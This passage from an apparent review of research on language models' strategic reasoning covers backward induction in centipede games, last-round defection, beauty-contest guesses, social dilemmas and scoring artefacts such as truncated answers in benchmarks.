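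Frontier systems can also contribute to the mathematics of equilibria. In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* presented a fast method for two-player games that need not be zero-sum. It finds strategies from which neither player can gain more than a fixed share of the payoff range by changing strategy, and it is the first such method to bring that share below one-third. OpenAI's coding agent Codex was central to finding the algorithm and developing the proof. Discovering an algorithm over a long research project is very different from solving a table in one reply, but a 9-billion-parameter model that had to answer in JSON is a poor basis for inferring the limits of frontier systems.

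The missing experiment would require few resources. A researcher could give one model 400 generated games at each size from 2 by 2 to 12 by 12, for a margin of error of about 5 points, and repeat the test at several thinking settings. A matched set of textbook games, with and without their names, would measure the effect of familiarity. The model should not have access to code, because it could use a linear-programming library to solve any zero-sum game of this size exactly. The results should include the exploitability of first answers, the valid-response rate and the scores of both simple rules.

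## Measuring how far ahead models reason in sequential games

In the previous section's payoff tables, both players choose simultaneously. In a sequential game they take turns, and a player can find the best first move by starting from the last move and working back. Few experiments measure how many moves language models can work back through. Most instead record whether a model cooperates near the end of a game, which depends on much more than looking ahead.

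### A four-move centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first experiment on the game in 1992, and *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (2010) describes their four-move version.

| Where the game ends | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
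| B takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| A takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| B takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| B passes at move 4 | $6.40 | $1.60 |

Backward induction solves it in four steps:

1. At move 4, B gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so B takes.
2. At move 3, A gets $1.60 by taking. If A passes, B takes and A gets $0.80, so A takes.
3. At move 2, B gets $0.80 by taking and $0.40 by passing, so B takes.
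4. At move 1, A gets $0.40 by taking and $0.20 by passing, so A takes.

The game ends at once and the players share 50 cents, although four passes would have given them $8.00.

People rarely play this way. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists experiments with different lengths, payoffs and groups of subjects that all found large departures from the solution. Passing can be sensible. Suppose A passes at move 1 and plans to take at move 3. If B passes at move 2 with probability q, A earns 0.20(1 − q) + 1.60q on average, which beats $0.40 when q is above one-seventh. The payoffs double at each move, so the same threshold applies at moves 2 and 3. Anyone who sees more than a one-in-seven chance that the other player will pass next should pass, however well they understand the game.

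The level-k model leads to a similar conclusion. A level-1 player expects random choices and passes until the last move, so B takes at move 4. At level 2, A takes at move 3, and at level 3, B takes at move 2. A takes at move 1 only at level 4 or higher, so a player who passes there could still be reasoning at level 3.

Some players may also pass because they want both players to earn more. According to *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), people mostly stop at the first opportunity when the pot stays constant. When the pot grows, they stop later in longer games.

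### The backward-induction horizon

A model's backward-induction horizon is the number of decisions in the longest game it solves at a stated success rate, such as 50 percent. "Solves" should mean finding the right action at every decision. If only the first move were scored, a model guessing between two actions would reach a 50 percent success rate in games of any length.

The simplest prediction assumes that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that an error at one step doesn't affect the others. It then solves a game of n decisions with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one-half gives

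n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Decisions, 50% success | Decisions, 90% success | Moves in a full two-action tree, 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 14 | 2 | 3 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 9 |

The horizon is roughly 0.7 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate from 5 to 1 percent makes the horizon five times as long. A modest improvement in accuracy could therefore look like a sudden increase in how far ahead a model reasons.

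The last column is much lower because of the game's structure. In a centipede game, one of the two actions ends the game, so a game of four moves has four decision points. If both actions lead to further play, a game of n moves has 2ⁿ − 1 decision points, which is 15 for four moves and 1,023 for ten. Anyone who reports a horizon should say whether they counted moves or decision points.

Researchers can also test the formula on longer games. A model that solves 80 percent of four-decision games should solve 0.8³, or 51 percent, of twelve-decision games. If it does much better or worse, the assumption of independent errors is probably wrong.

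A model might do better by correcting its mistakes. If it is 99 percent accurate per step and catches half of its errors, its effective accuracy is 99.5 percent, and its horizon doubles to about 138 steps. Extra thinking time could help it do this, provided it doesn't also change steps that were right.

A single rule can also solve games of every length. The solution to any standard centipede game is to take at once. A model that has memorised this rule will do as well with 400 moves as with four, so its success rate does not measure how far ahead it looks.

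Performance may fall faster than the formula predicts if errors become more common as the prompt grows. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) asked a model to choose a move and state its beliefs in a chess variant with hidden information. The share of readable, valid answers fell from 86 percent in the model's first 25 moves to 48 percent in the next 25. In a version with nothing hidden, the share fell from 86 to 66 percent. A researcher who tested only late positions could mistake this decline for an inability to look ahead.

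### Teo's tests of the ending

Teo tested whether Qwen 2.5 models play a public goods game differently depending on what they are told about when it ends. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player. Teo told the models that the game would last ten rounds in one condition, and that each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another in a second. In a third, the instructions didn't mention the ending.

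Only the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model gave more when the number of rounds was indefinite, which is the direction theory predicts. Suppose all four players give everything, and all stop giving permanently once anyone holds back. A player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 tokens in that round and loses 12 in every later one. With an 80 percent chance of continuing, four more rounds follow on average, so holding back loses more than it gains. The indefinite game lasts five rounds on average, half as long as the fixed one, so the model wasn't simply giving more in longer games.

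Teo then told the model outright that it was in the final round, but at four of the five temperatures it still gave its usual amount. Teo concludes that the model recognises the general type of game but doesn't reason backward from the end.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. In the last round, a selfish player only has to compare keeping one token with getting 0.4 back, which takes no backward reasoning. A model that still gives has either failed to make this comparison or isn't trying to maximise its own tokens, a goal that Teo's neutral instructions didn't include. The example prompt in Teo's appendix is also confusing, because it describes a ten-round game, lists the results of two rounds, and then announces the final round. If the real prompts had the same gap, the model may not have known whether it was really in the final round. It also had to answer with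 only a number, so the test provides little evidence about what it could do with written reasoning.

### Last-round defection in frontier models

Affonso reports that cooperation changed much more sharply near the end of the game for some larger models. Each prompt stated that the game had ten rounds. The table shows the cooperation rates (%) of seven of the models across ten kinds of cooperation game against scripted opponents.

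| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 44.6 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 69.0 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
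| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |

The two Gemini models and GPT-4.1 collapse to defection in the last round of this benchmark. Most of the Claude models do not, although Teo describes the models in general as collapsing. Gemini 3 Pro went from cooperating in 33 of 61 games in round 9 to none in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 40 of 72 to 41. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not apply backward induction to these choices.

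The defection starts late. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stays between 54 and 67 percent from round 2 to round 9 and doesn't decline steadily toward the end. GPT-4.1's rate declines slightly from round 7. The fall between rounds 1 and 2 is probably retaliation, since some scripted opponents defect in the first round.

Defecting only in round 10 takes one step of reasoning, because no later round remains in which the other player could retaliate. Full unravelling, where both players defect from round 1, takes ten steps. If both players will defect in round 10 whatever happens, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves this for a repeated game in which players choose whether to pay a cost to help another. None of the seven models in the table unravelled in this way.

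The models may still have been able to work it out. In the standard prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, mutual cooperation pays 3 points each, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5. One of the scripted opponents copied the model's previous move. Against that opponent, cooperating in round 9 and defecting in round 10 earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting in both earns 5 + 1 = 6. A model that can reason through all ten steps should therefore still cooperate with that opponent until the last round.

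Game theorists also disagree about whether unravelling is the right prediction. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), a player commits to one rule for the whole game, so they can't defect in the last round without also becoming less cooperative earlier. Full cooperation then survives a known ending if

(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R)

where H is the number of rounds, R and P are the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and T is the lone defector's payoff. With Affonso's payoffs, three rounds are enough. This theory fits players who cooperate to the end, but not the Gemini models' sudden switch.

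### Why early defection isn't evidence of foresight

A model that defects from the first round matches the backward-induction solution, but a model that ignores the future would play the same way. GPT-5 Nano defected from the first round in Affonso's games, cooperating in no more than 3 percent of cases in any round.

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found this kind of short-sightedness in Qwen3-8B. In one example, the model called the chance that its opponent would cooperate p, calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and chose to defect because 4p + 1 is always larger. The calculation is correct for a single round, but the model was in the third round of 30, and the calculation leaves out how defecting could affect later rounds.

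The researchers then added a reminder that maximising the payoff from one round may not give the highest total. Qwen3-8B already cooperated more with generous opponents than with exploitative ones, and the reminder widened the gap in cooperation rates from 53 to 80 percentage points. In a separate test with ten-round matches, the reminder also delayed the first defection. Thinking further ahead seems to have made the model more cooperative, the opposite of what unravelling would produce.

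Jung and colleagues recorded the round in which each player first defected. If players learn to reason backward, this round should come earlier from one match to the next. Instead, the five open models they tested, all with 7 to 12 billion parameters, often defected early at random or switched between cooperating and defecting. An average cooperation rate would not distinguish this behavior from learning to reason backward.

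### Language models in the centipede game

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on a six-move centipede game. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each move, and whoever takes gets three-quarters of it. If nobody takes, the players get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other. The backward-induction solution in both versions is to take at move 1. The researchers turned reasoning off and, at each move, measured the probability that each model's first token meant "take".

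GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B came closest to the backward-induction solution, choosing to take almost every time at most moves. Of these, only Gemma had shown that it understood the game, so the other two models' choices may not reflect backward induction. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.4 Mini had success rates below 23 percent on a comprehension test about the rules, while most of the other models scored above 97 percent.

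In the version with an even split, GPT-5.1 passed at every move, including the last, where taking would have given it three-quarters of the pot instead of half. The last move requires no look-ahead, so the model probably preferred the fair outcome. GPT-5.4 took every time from the third move on. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the newer model to be less eager to please, though they didn't test this.

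They also told the models how much weight to give the other player's payoff. Models told to give it more weight were less likely to take at every move except the last one in the version that ends with nothing, where passing hurts both players. The instruction shouldn't have changed how far ahead the models could look, so the same ability to look ahead can produce very different take rates.

Every game in the experiment had six moves, so it doesn't measure how many moves ahead models reason. Affonso's centipede games had six or ten moves, but the strategic depth score combines them with other games, so it can't show whether thinking helped more in the ten-move game.

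*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, tested backward induction more directly. It has multiple-choice questions on 49 skills, including finding the best action by working back from the end of a game. The paper tested 14 models, from the 7-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4 Turbo. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters didn't reliably beat guessing across the whole benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the 14, did worse than guessing when it had to pick the best response to a known action. Backward induction uses that skill at every step, so a low backward induction score from these models would be weak evidence of how far ahead they could look. Current models are far stronger, but it still makes sense to test the single step before testing the whole chain.

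### Looking ahead in board games

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring look-ahead at different thinking budgets. The researchers had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a 4 by 9 board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, they used GPT-5 to turn each written chain of reasoning into a tree of the moves and replies the model had considered.

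The models' average look-ahead ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves. Earlier research put human players at 4 to 6, but researchers inferred those depths by fitting a model to people's choices, while the language models' depths include only the moves they wrote down.

Running GPT-OSS-120B at high instead of medium effort produced larger trees and more wins. Larger trees can be wider, deeper, or both, and width seemed to matter more across the 14 models. Models that considered more first moves won more often, while depth made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for width.

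The models also seemed to make little use of the deeper moves in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues compared two formulas for predicting a model's move, one that used the whole tree and one that scored only the position right after each candidate move. When their predictions differed, the formula that scored only the next position was alone in being right 1,236 times, and the full-tree formula 512 times. The written trees may have been too incomplete for the full-tree formula to work well, since they often include only one or two replies. But removing paragraphs about shallow moves also affected the final move more than removing paragraphs about deeper ones.

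A good move can also follow from reasoning that is plainly wrong. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to play tic-tac-toe. On a board with one O and six empty squares, the model wrote that there were two Os and one empty square, then chose an optimal move. It probably chose the move by recognising a pattern in the prompt rather than by using the analysis it wrote.

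There is therefore little controlled evidence on look-ahead. None of these studies tested the same model on unfamiliar games of increasing length while varying its thinking budget, and none compared several sizes of one model family on such games. Nobody can yet say how many moves ahead any of the strongest models of December 2026 can reason by backward induction.

### A test that separates ability, preference and belief

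A model may pass in a centipede game because it can't look ahead, because it favors higher earnings for the other player, or because it predicts that the other player will pass. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by changing how the other player chooses moves and who receives that player's winnings.

| Opponent | Who gets its winnings | Possible reasons for passing |
|---|---|---|
| A program that maximises its own payoff and never makes mistakes | Nobody | Failure to look ahead |
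| The same program | A person | Failure to look ahead, or concern for the person |
| A program that copies a past human player | Nobody | Failure to look ahead, or belief that it will pass |
| The same human-like program | A person | Any of the three |

If the model passes more often in the second row than in the first, it probably gives weight to the other player's payoff. If it passes more often in the third row than in the first, its beliefs about the opponent probably explain the difference. The researcher can also ask the model how likely the opponent is to pass. In the four-move game above, passing is reasonable if the model puts that probability above one-seventh.

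This comparison explains why a model passes. Measuring its horizon takes a further set of games:

1. Check that the model can say what each player gets after a given sequence of moves, and that it picks the better payoff when only the last move remains.
2. Generate games with random payoffs, so that "take at once" isn't always right. Keep only those in which looking one move less far ahead would lead to a different first move.
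3. Use the first row's opponent, tell the model to maximise its own payoff, and state clearly when the game ends. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to correct a result because they had scored a game with a hidden ending as if the players knew it.
4. Ask about one decision at a time. Hu and colleagues found that people take later in centipedes when they must say in advance at which move they will take.
5. Test several lengths, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 decisions, with about 200 games at each. This gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points near 50 percent success. Add irrelevant text to the shorter prompts so that all of them are equally long.
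6. Repeat the test at several thinking budgets, then with several sizes of one model family, and record the tokens used.
7. Estimate p from the short games and predict the success rate in the long ones. A success rate that barely falls with length suggests a shortcut or good error correction. If it drops suddenly at one length, check first whether the model ran out of tokens.

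## When deeper reasoning earns more and when it earns less

A model that reasons through more steps than its opponents can still earn less than they do. It earns the most by reasoning exactly one step further than they actually do, so it also has to estimate how deeply they reason.

### The best depth against real people

The students in Nagel's two-thirds game guessed 36.7 on average, which made the winning target 24.5.

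| Steps from 50 | Guess | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 24.5 |

Three steps of reasoning do slightly worse than one, and the equilibrium guess is almost as far from the target as a guess of 50. If k steps of reasoning lead to a guess of 50 × (2/3)^k, the students' average corresponds to 0.76 steps. The target corresponds to 1.76, exactly one step more, because it is two-thirds of the average.

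A small miss doesn't guarantee a prize, since only the closest guess wins. The player's own guess also moves the average. If the other n − 1 players average m and the multiplier is p, the guess that lands exactly on the target is

x = p(n − 1)m / (n − p)

When m is 36.7, the best choice is 24.0 with 18 players and 21.0 with three. With two players, the best choice is still 0, whatever the other player chooses.

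In the 11–20 game, the expected payoff of a request is the amount requested plus 20 shekels times the share of players who request one shekel more. The table applies this formula to the choices that Arad and Rubinstein recorded.

| Request | Steps | Students choosing it (%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 12 | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 30 | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 32 | 23.0 |
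| 16 | 4 | 6 | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 16.2 |
| 14 | 6 | 6 | 14.2 |
| 13 | 7 | 3 | 14.2 |
| 12 | 8 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 11 | 9 | 4 | 11.0 |

Reasoning three steps earns the most, and reasoning five steps earns less than not reasoning at all. But four steps would have earned more than three if 17 had been more popular than 18 by over 5 percentage points instead of 2, which could easily happen by chance with 108 students. The average student could expect 20.3 shekels, barely more than someone who asked for 20.

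The most profitable depth of reasoning depends on the game's rules. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) reports that 47 percent of players asked for 19 and 13 percent for 20 in the version where 20 also wins the bonus against 11. Two steps of reasoning earn more than three against these players, because asking for 18 earns 27.4 on average and asking for 17 earns at most 25.

### What models' guesses would have won

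In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 16 beauty contests that other researchers had already run with people. Each model answered 50 times per contest, and the prompt described the opponents. The table covers the four large-group contests with a known human average. The last column is the average distance between a model's mean guess and the target, so it doesn't reflect the scatter of individual guesses.

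| | Students, ×1/2 | Students, ×2/3 | First-year students, ×2/3 | Conference audience, ×2/3 | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 27.1 | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 | |
| Target | 13.5 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 | 5.9 |
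| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 | 12.2 |
| Always two steps | 12.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 3.9 |

Nearly all the models guessed below the human average, and Alekseenko and colleagues describe them as more sophisticated than people. By that standard, Llama 4 Maverick is the most sophisticated of the five, but its guesses were the furthest from winning. Only Claude's guesses were closer to winning than those from a fixed rule of using two steps of reasoning against every opponent, and the difference was small.

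Lower guesses did help in an extra test on older Llama models. Over the same four contests, the model with 1 billion parameters missed the target by 36.4 on average, the one with 70 billion by 15.1 and the one with 405 billion by 6.2. The smaller models had guessed far too high, so the larger models' lower guesses were nearer the target. Llama 4 Maverick guessed lower still and fell below the target.

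*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) puts its language-model players at zero to one step of reasoning, below human results, although other studies find that models reason more deeply than people. Against Nagel's students, a player who always took one step would have come about as close to the target as one who always took three.

### Did the models adjust to their opponents?

Alekseenko and colleagues used six checks to test whether models adjust their guesses to the game, and all five models passed every check. One check compared guesses under two multipliers, and the other five compared guesses against different opponents. For example, the models guessed lower against people who scored high on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, than against people who scored low.

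The prompt described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so a higher guess against weak players may mean that the model was imitating a weak player rather than judging its opponents skillfully.

The other problem is that one of the five comparisons rewards a mistake. In its two-player game, 0 is the best guess against anyone, but every model guessed higher against first-year students than against a conference audience. Llama averaged 18.66 against the students and 0.88 against the audience, which fits 48 answers of 0 and two of 22. In the original experiment, 10 percent of the students and 37 percent of the audience chose 0. A player who always chose 0 would have won an average of 95 percent of the prize money against the students and about 82 percent against the audience. Any higher guess loses to everyone who chose 0, so it could have won at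 most 90 and 63 percent, respectively. GPT-4o classified the models' explanations and found none that showed why 0 can't be beaten.

### When people know they are playing a model

People also change their guesses depending on who they think they are playing. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player, two-thirds beauty contest for a £3 prize. They guessed 29 on average against other people and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2 percent against people to 15.3 percent, or 11 students, against the models. Six of the 11 expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate by sharing the prize.

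Part of the drop may come from practice, because every student played against people first. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game was the first task. Without that session, the difference shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant, though choices of 0 still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 percent.

A model in a mixed group may therefore need to guess lower when people know it is playing. The formula above gives a best guess in a three-player game of 16.6 if the others average 29, and 13.1 if they average 23.

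The students' expectations turned out to be wrong, but this didn't reduce their winnings. Both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, had guessed 50, and any lower number beats two guesses of 50. Even 0 wins, because the target is then 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. A student who expected strong opponents earned the same £3 as one who expected weak ones, so winnings alone couldn't show who had judged the models correctly.

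### Good beliefs, poor moves

Even a correct judgement of the opponent helps only if the player acts on it, and people often don't. Barak and Costa-Gomes found that 82 percent of the students gave the winning reply when shown their opponents' numbers. But in a two-player version where the students had to predict the numbers themselves, only 24 percent made a choice that fitted their own predictions.

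Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the same gap inside language models. They trained linear probes, which are simple readouts, to recover facts about the opponent from a model's internal activity just before it chose a move. The main tests used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, all far weaker than the strongest models of December 2026. The models had to answer without written reasoning.

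In one test, the opponent was one of two types, and the model saw a history of the opponent's moves. At the first stage, the prompt gave how often each type made each move, such as playing A 28 percent or 63 percent of the time. At the second, these frequencies also depended on whether a round was red or blue. At the third, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out each type's equilibrium strategy before comparing it with the history. The probes identified the type more than 75 percent of the time at the first stage for the two larger models, and less than 65 percent at the second, where guessing would give 50 percent. At the third stage, accuracy stayed low or fell further. The stages differ in more than the number of inferences, so the decline can't be attributed only to the need to chain more inferences together.

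The other gap is between belief and action. Sobotka and colleagues compared each model's expected payoff with what it would have earned by replying optimally to its own decoded belief. The optimal reply did better in about 95 percent of games. That figure sounds worse than it is because it counts any gain, even when the model gave the right action a 99 percent chance. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B earned only 34 percent of the available improvement over random play, but could have earned nearly all of it by replying optimally to its decoded belief.

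Wrong beliefs about what the opponent will do can't explain much of this. The payoffs were random, and in half of all random games with two actions per player, a given player has one action that pays more whatever the opponent does. In the example prompt, B pays 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's action, while A pays 4.2 or 4.4. A preference for the letter A was part of the problem, and it persisted when the researchers listed B first.

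The newer models, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better. The researchers tested them through what they wrote because outsiders can't read their internal activity. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, still became less accurate as it chained inferences. GPT-5 and Claude, which could write out their reasoning, did better at the second stage than at the first. The researchers give payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini. In 8.5 percent of two-action games and 28.1 percent of three-action games, it could have earned more by following its own stated belief. The gap has narrowed a lot, but it seems to widen again as games get larger.

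### When equilibrium is worth the lost winnings

In a two-player zero-sum game, there is a good argument for equilibrium play even if it wins less against weak opponents. A model that departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent can be exploited in return.

In the zero-sum game from the section on equilibria, the row player wins 2 by playing Top against Left and loses 1 by playing Top against Right. By playing the equilibrium mix, which uses Top 40 percent of the time, the row player earns 0.2 on average whatever the opponent does.

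Suppose past play suggests that the opponent picks Left 60 percent of the time. Always choosing Top would then earn 0.8, but it would earn −1 if the opponent has anticipated this and switched to Right. Exploiting the opponent is worth the risk if the chance of such a switch is below one-third. The chance is probably lower than that for a novice and higher for an expert who has studied the model's past games.

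A player who merely avoids losing seldom comes first in a tournament. Colonel Blotto is a two-player game in which each side spreads its troops over several battlefields and wins those where it has more. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Yet* that people still outperformed language models in a Blotto tournament.

The argument doesn't carry over to the two games at the start of this section. A beauty contest has a fixed prize, but with three or more players a guess of 0 guarantees nothing. In the 11–20 game, the equilibrium is to ask for 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 with probabilities of 25, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent. Against an opponent who always asks for 11, this mix earns only 16.75 on average, while asking for 20 guarantees 20. Against the students it earns 20.3, compared with 23.0 for the best reply.

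### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each player does best by being selfish, but everyone does better if all cooperate. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game in which four players each keep a sum or give it to a project that doubles the gifts and splits the total equally. Each giver gets back only half of their own gift, but if all four give, each ends up with twice as much as if all four keep.

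The table shows how often models cooperated in 100 one-round games, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Models | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 96, 20 | 95, 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100, 2 | 96, 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99, 93 | 100, 96 |

In a single round, keeping its points maximizes a player's own payoff, so a model that keeps them hasn't made a mistake if that payoff is its goal. Over repeated rounds, the same choice can reduce its earnings. Li and Shirado ran ten-round games with every mix of GPT-4o and o1. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from what GPT-4o gave. But GPT-4o gave less as the rounds went on, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less. Groups of four GPT-4os earned 3,932 points, and groups of four o1s earned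 740. Full cooperation can only double a player's points, so these totals probably leave out the points that players started with. Including those would make the relative gap much smaller.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in groups of seven that could also punish and reward each other. Four standard models gave on average 13.7 to 18.7 of their 20 tokens per round, while the reasoning-trained models gave 5.4 to 12.6. o1-mini gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69 percent of cases, and no standard model ever gave that little.

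More thinking didn't simply mean more selfishness, though. The same study ran o3-mini at three effort levels.

| Effort | Average gift | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 37.0 |

As reasoning effort rose, gifts increased but payoffs fell because of punishment, which costs the punisher one token and the target three. Without punishment, the average payoff would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average gift, or 47.5 at high effort. The actual average was 10.6 tokens lower, equivalent to about 2.6 punishment tokens per player per round. GPT-4o-mini, a standard model, gave generously but lost so much to punishment that it earned less than o1-preview.

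It is unclear to what extent reasoning itself causes free-riding. In the first table, only the Claude 3.7 Sonnet pair compares the same model with thinking off and on, and it shows the smallest change. Li and Shirado, however, cut GPT-4o's cooperation from 96 to 33 percent by making it work through 15 steps first. But GPT-4o wrote those steps itself, and in one published example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", which gave the model a goal as well as a method of reasoning.

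Models sometimes fail to cooperate even when they lose nothing by helping, as in the tasks that *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied. There, o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private notes. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever withheld help on purpose but still did badly because it wasn't competent enough. A low group payoff can therefore come from selfish reasoning, costly punishment or incompetence, and each needs a different fix.

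### Scoring adaptation apart from depth

A test of adaptation needs at least two groups of opponents with different best replies. The score is how far the model's choice moves divided by how far the best choice moves, so 1 is ideal. In the beauty contest, the target was 6.9 lower for the conference audience than for the first-year students. GPT-4o's guess fell by 5.6 and Claude's by 5.2, for scores of about 0.8. GPT-4o mini adjusted too little, scoring 0.3, while Gemini and Llama adjusted too much, scoring 2.3 and 2.2.

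This score has to be considered with the size of the model's error, because a model can adjust its guess by the right amount from the wrong starting point. GPT-4o did this, and its guesses were 7 to 8 too high against both groups. A depth estimate would add little here, since it can't show whether the model chose that depth to suit the opponent.

When a model earns less than it could, the loss splits into two parts. Let π(a) be the expected payoff of the model's action a against the opponents' real choices, a* the best action against those choices, and b the best reply to the model's own stated prediction:

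π(a*) − π(a) = [π(a*) − π(b)] + [π(b) − π(a)]

The first bracket is the payoff lost by misjudging the opponents, and the second is the payoff lost by not acting on that judgement. Suppose a model in the 11–20 game predicts that everyone will choose 19, and then chooses 15. The best reply to its prediction is 18, which earns 20.4 shekels against the real students. The best action, 17, earns 23.0, and 15 earns 16.2. The model therefore loses 2.6 shekels by misjudging the students and another 4.2 by not acting on its own prediction. The second loss can be negative if the model's choice happens to earn more than the best reply to its prediction, so it should be averaged over many games.

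The opponents should be real people wherever possible. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests models' beauty-contest choices against records of people playing on the MobLab platform, which avoids guessing how people would behave. The prompt should describe those people without telling the model that it resembles them. The test should also include a game where adjusting is wrong, such as the two-player beauty contest, to expose models that guess higher against novices out of habit. A model should count as adaptive only if it earns more than a fixed two-step rule across all the groups. In social dilemmas, the researcher should tell the model whose payoff to maximise, then report its own earnings, its partners' earnings and the group's total separately.

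## Ruling out other causes of an apparent gain

One model can outscore another on any of the tests described so far without reasoning more deeply. The first step is to check the test itself for faults, because wrong recorded answers would invalidate every later comparison.

### Cut-off answers

A reasoning-trained model can use up its token limit before it gives an answer. Kimi K2 Thinking did this in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, and their software then filled in a move. The same fault affected all five of their games.

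In February 2026, they had run 1,855 games among seven models, limiting each answer to 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. The table shows what their software recorded when it couldn't read an answer, and the percentage of valid moves for the three worst-affected models. A move is valid if the recorded action matches the one in the model's raw response.

| Game | Substitute move | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
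|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | The lowest claim, which is never a bluff | 0.5 | 14.0 | 80.5 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 21.7 | 99.0 | 77.4 |
| Sealed-bid auction | Bid half the item's value | 11.4 | 100 | not tested |
| Giving and guessing clues | Fixed values | 14.0 | 76.4 | 35.3 |
| Saying the same word | Stray text, often "word" | 17.0 | 97.3 | 18.0 |

Kimi returned nothing in 1,498 of its 1,920 turns in the prisoner's dilemma. The published counts imply that its blank answers rose from about a third of turns in the first two rounds to over 90 percent by rounds 9 and 10, probably because a longer history gave it more to think about. Its recorded cooperation fell from 77 to 5 percent over 15 rounds, and the first version of the paper credited it with "strategic defection timing". Pechon-Elkins and Chun later withdrew Kimi's entire strategic profile.

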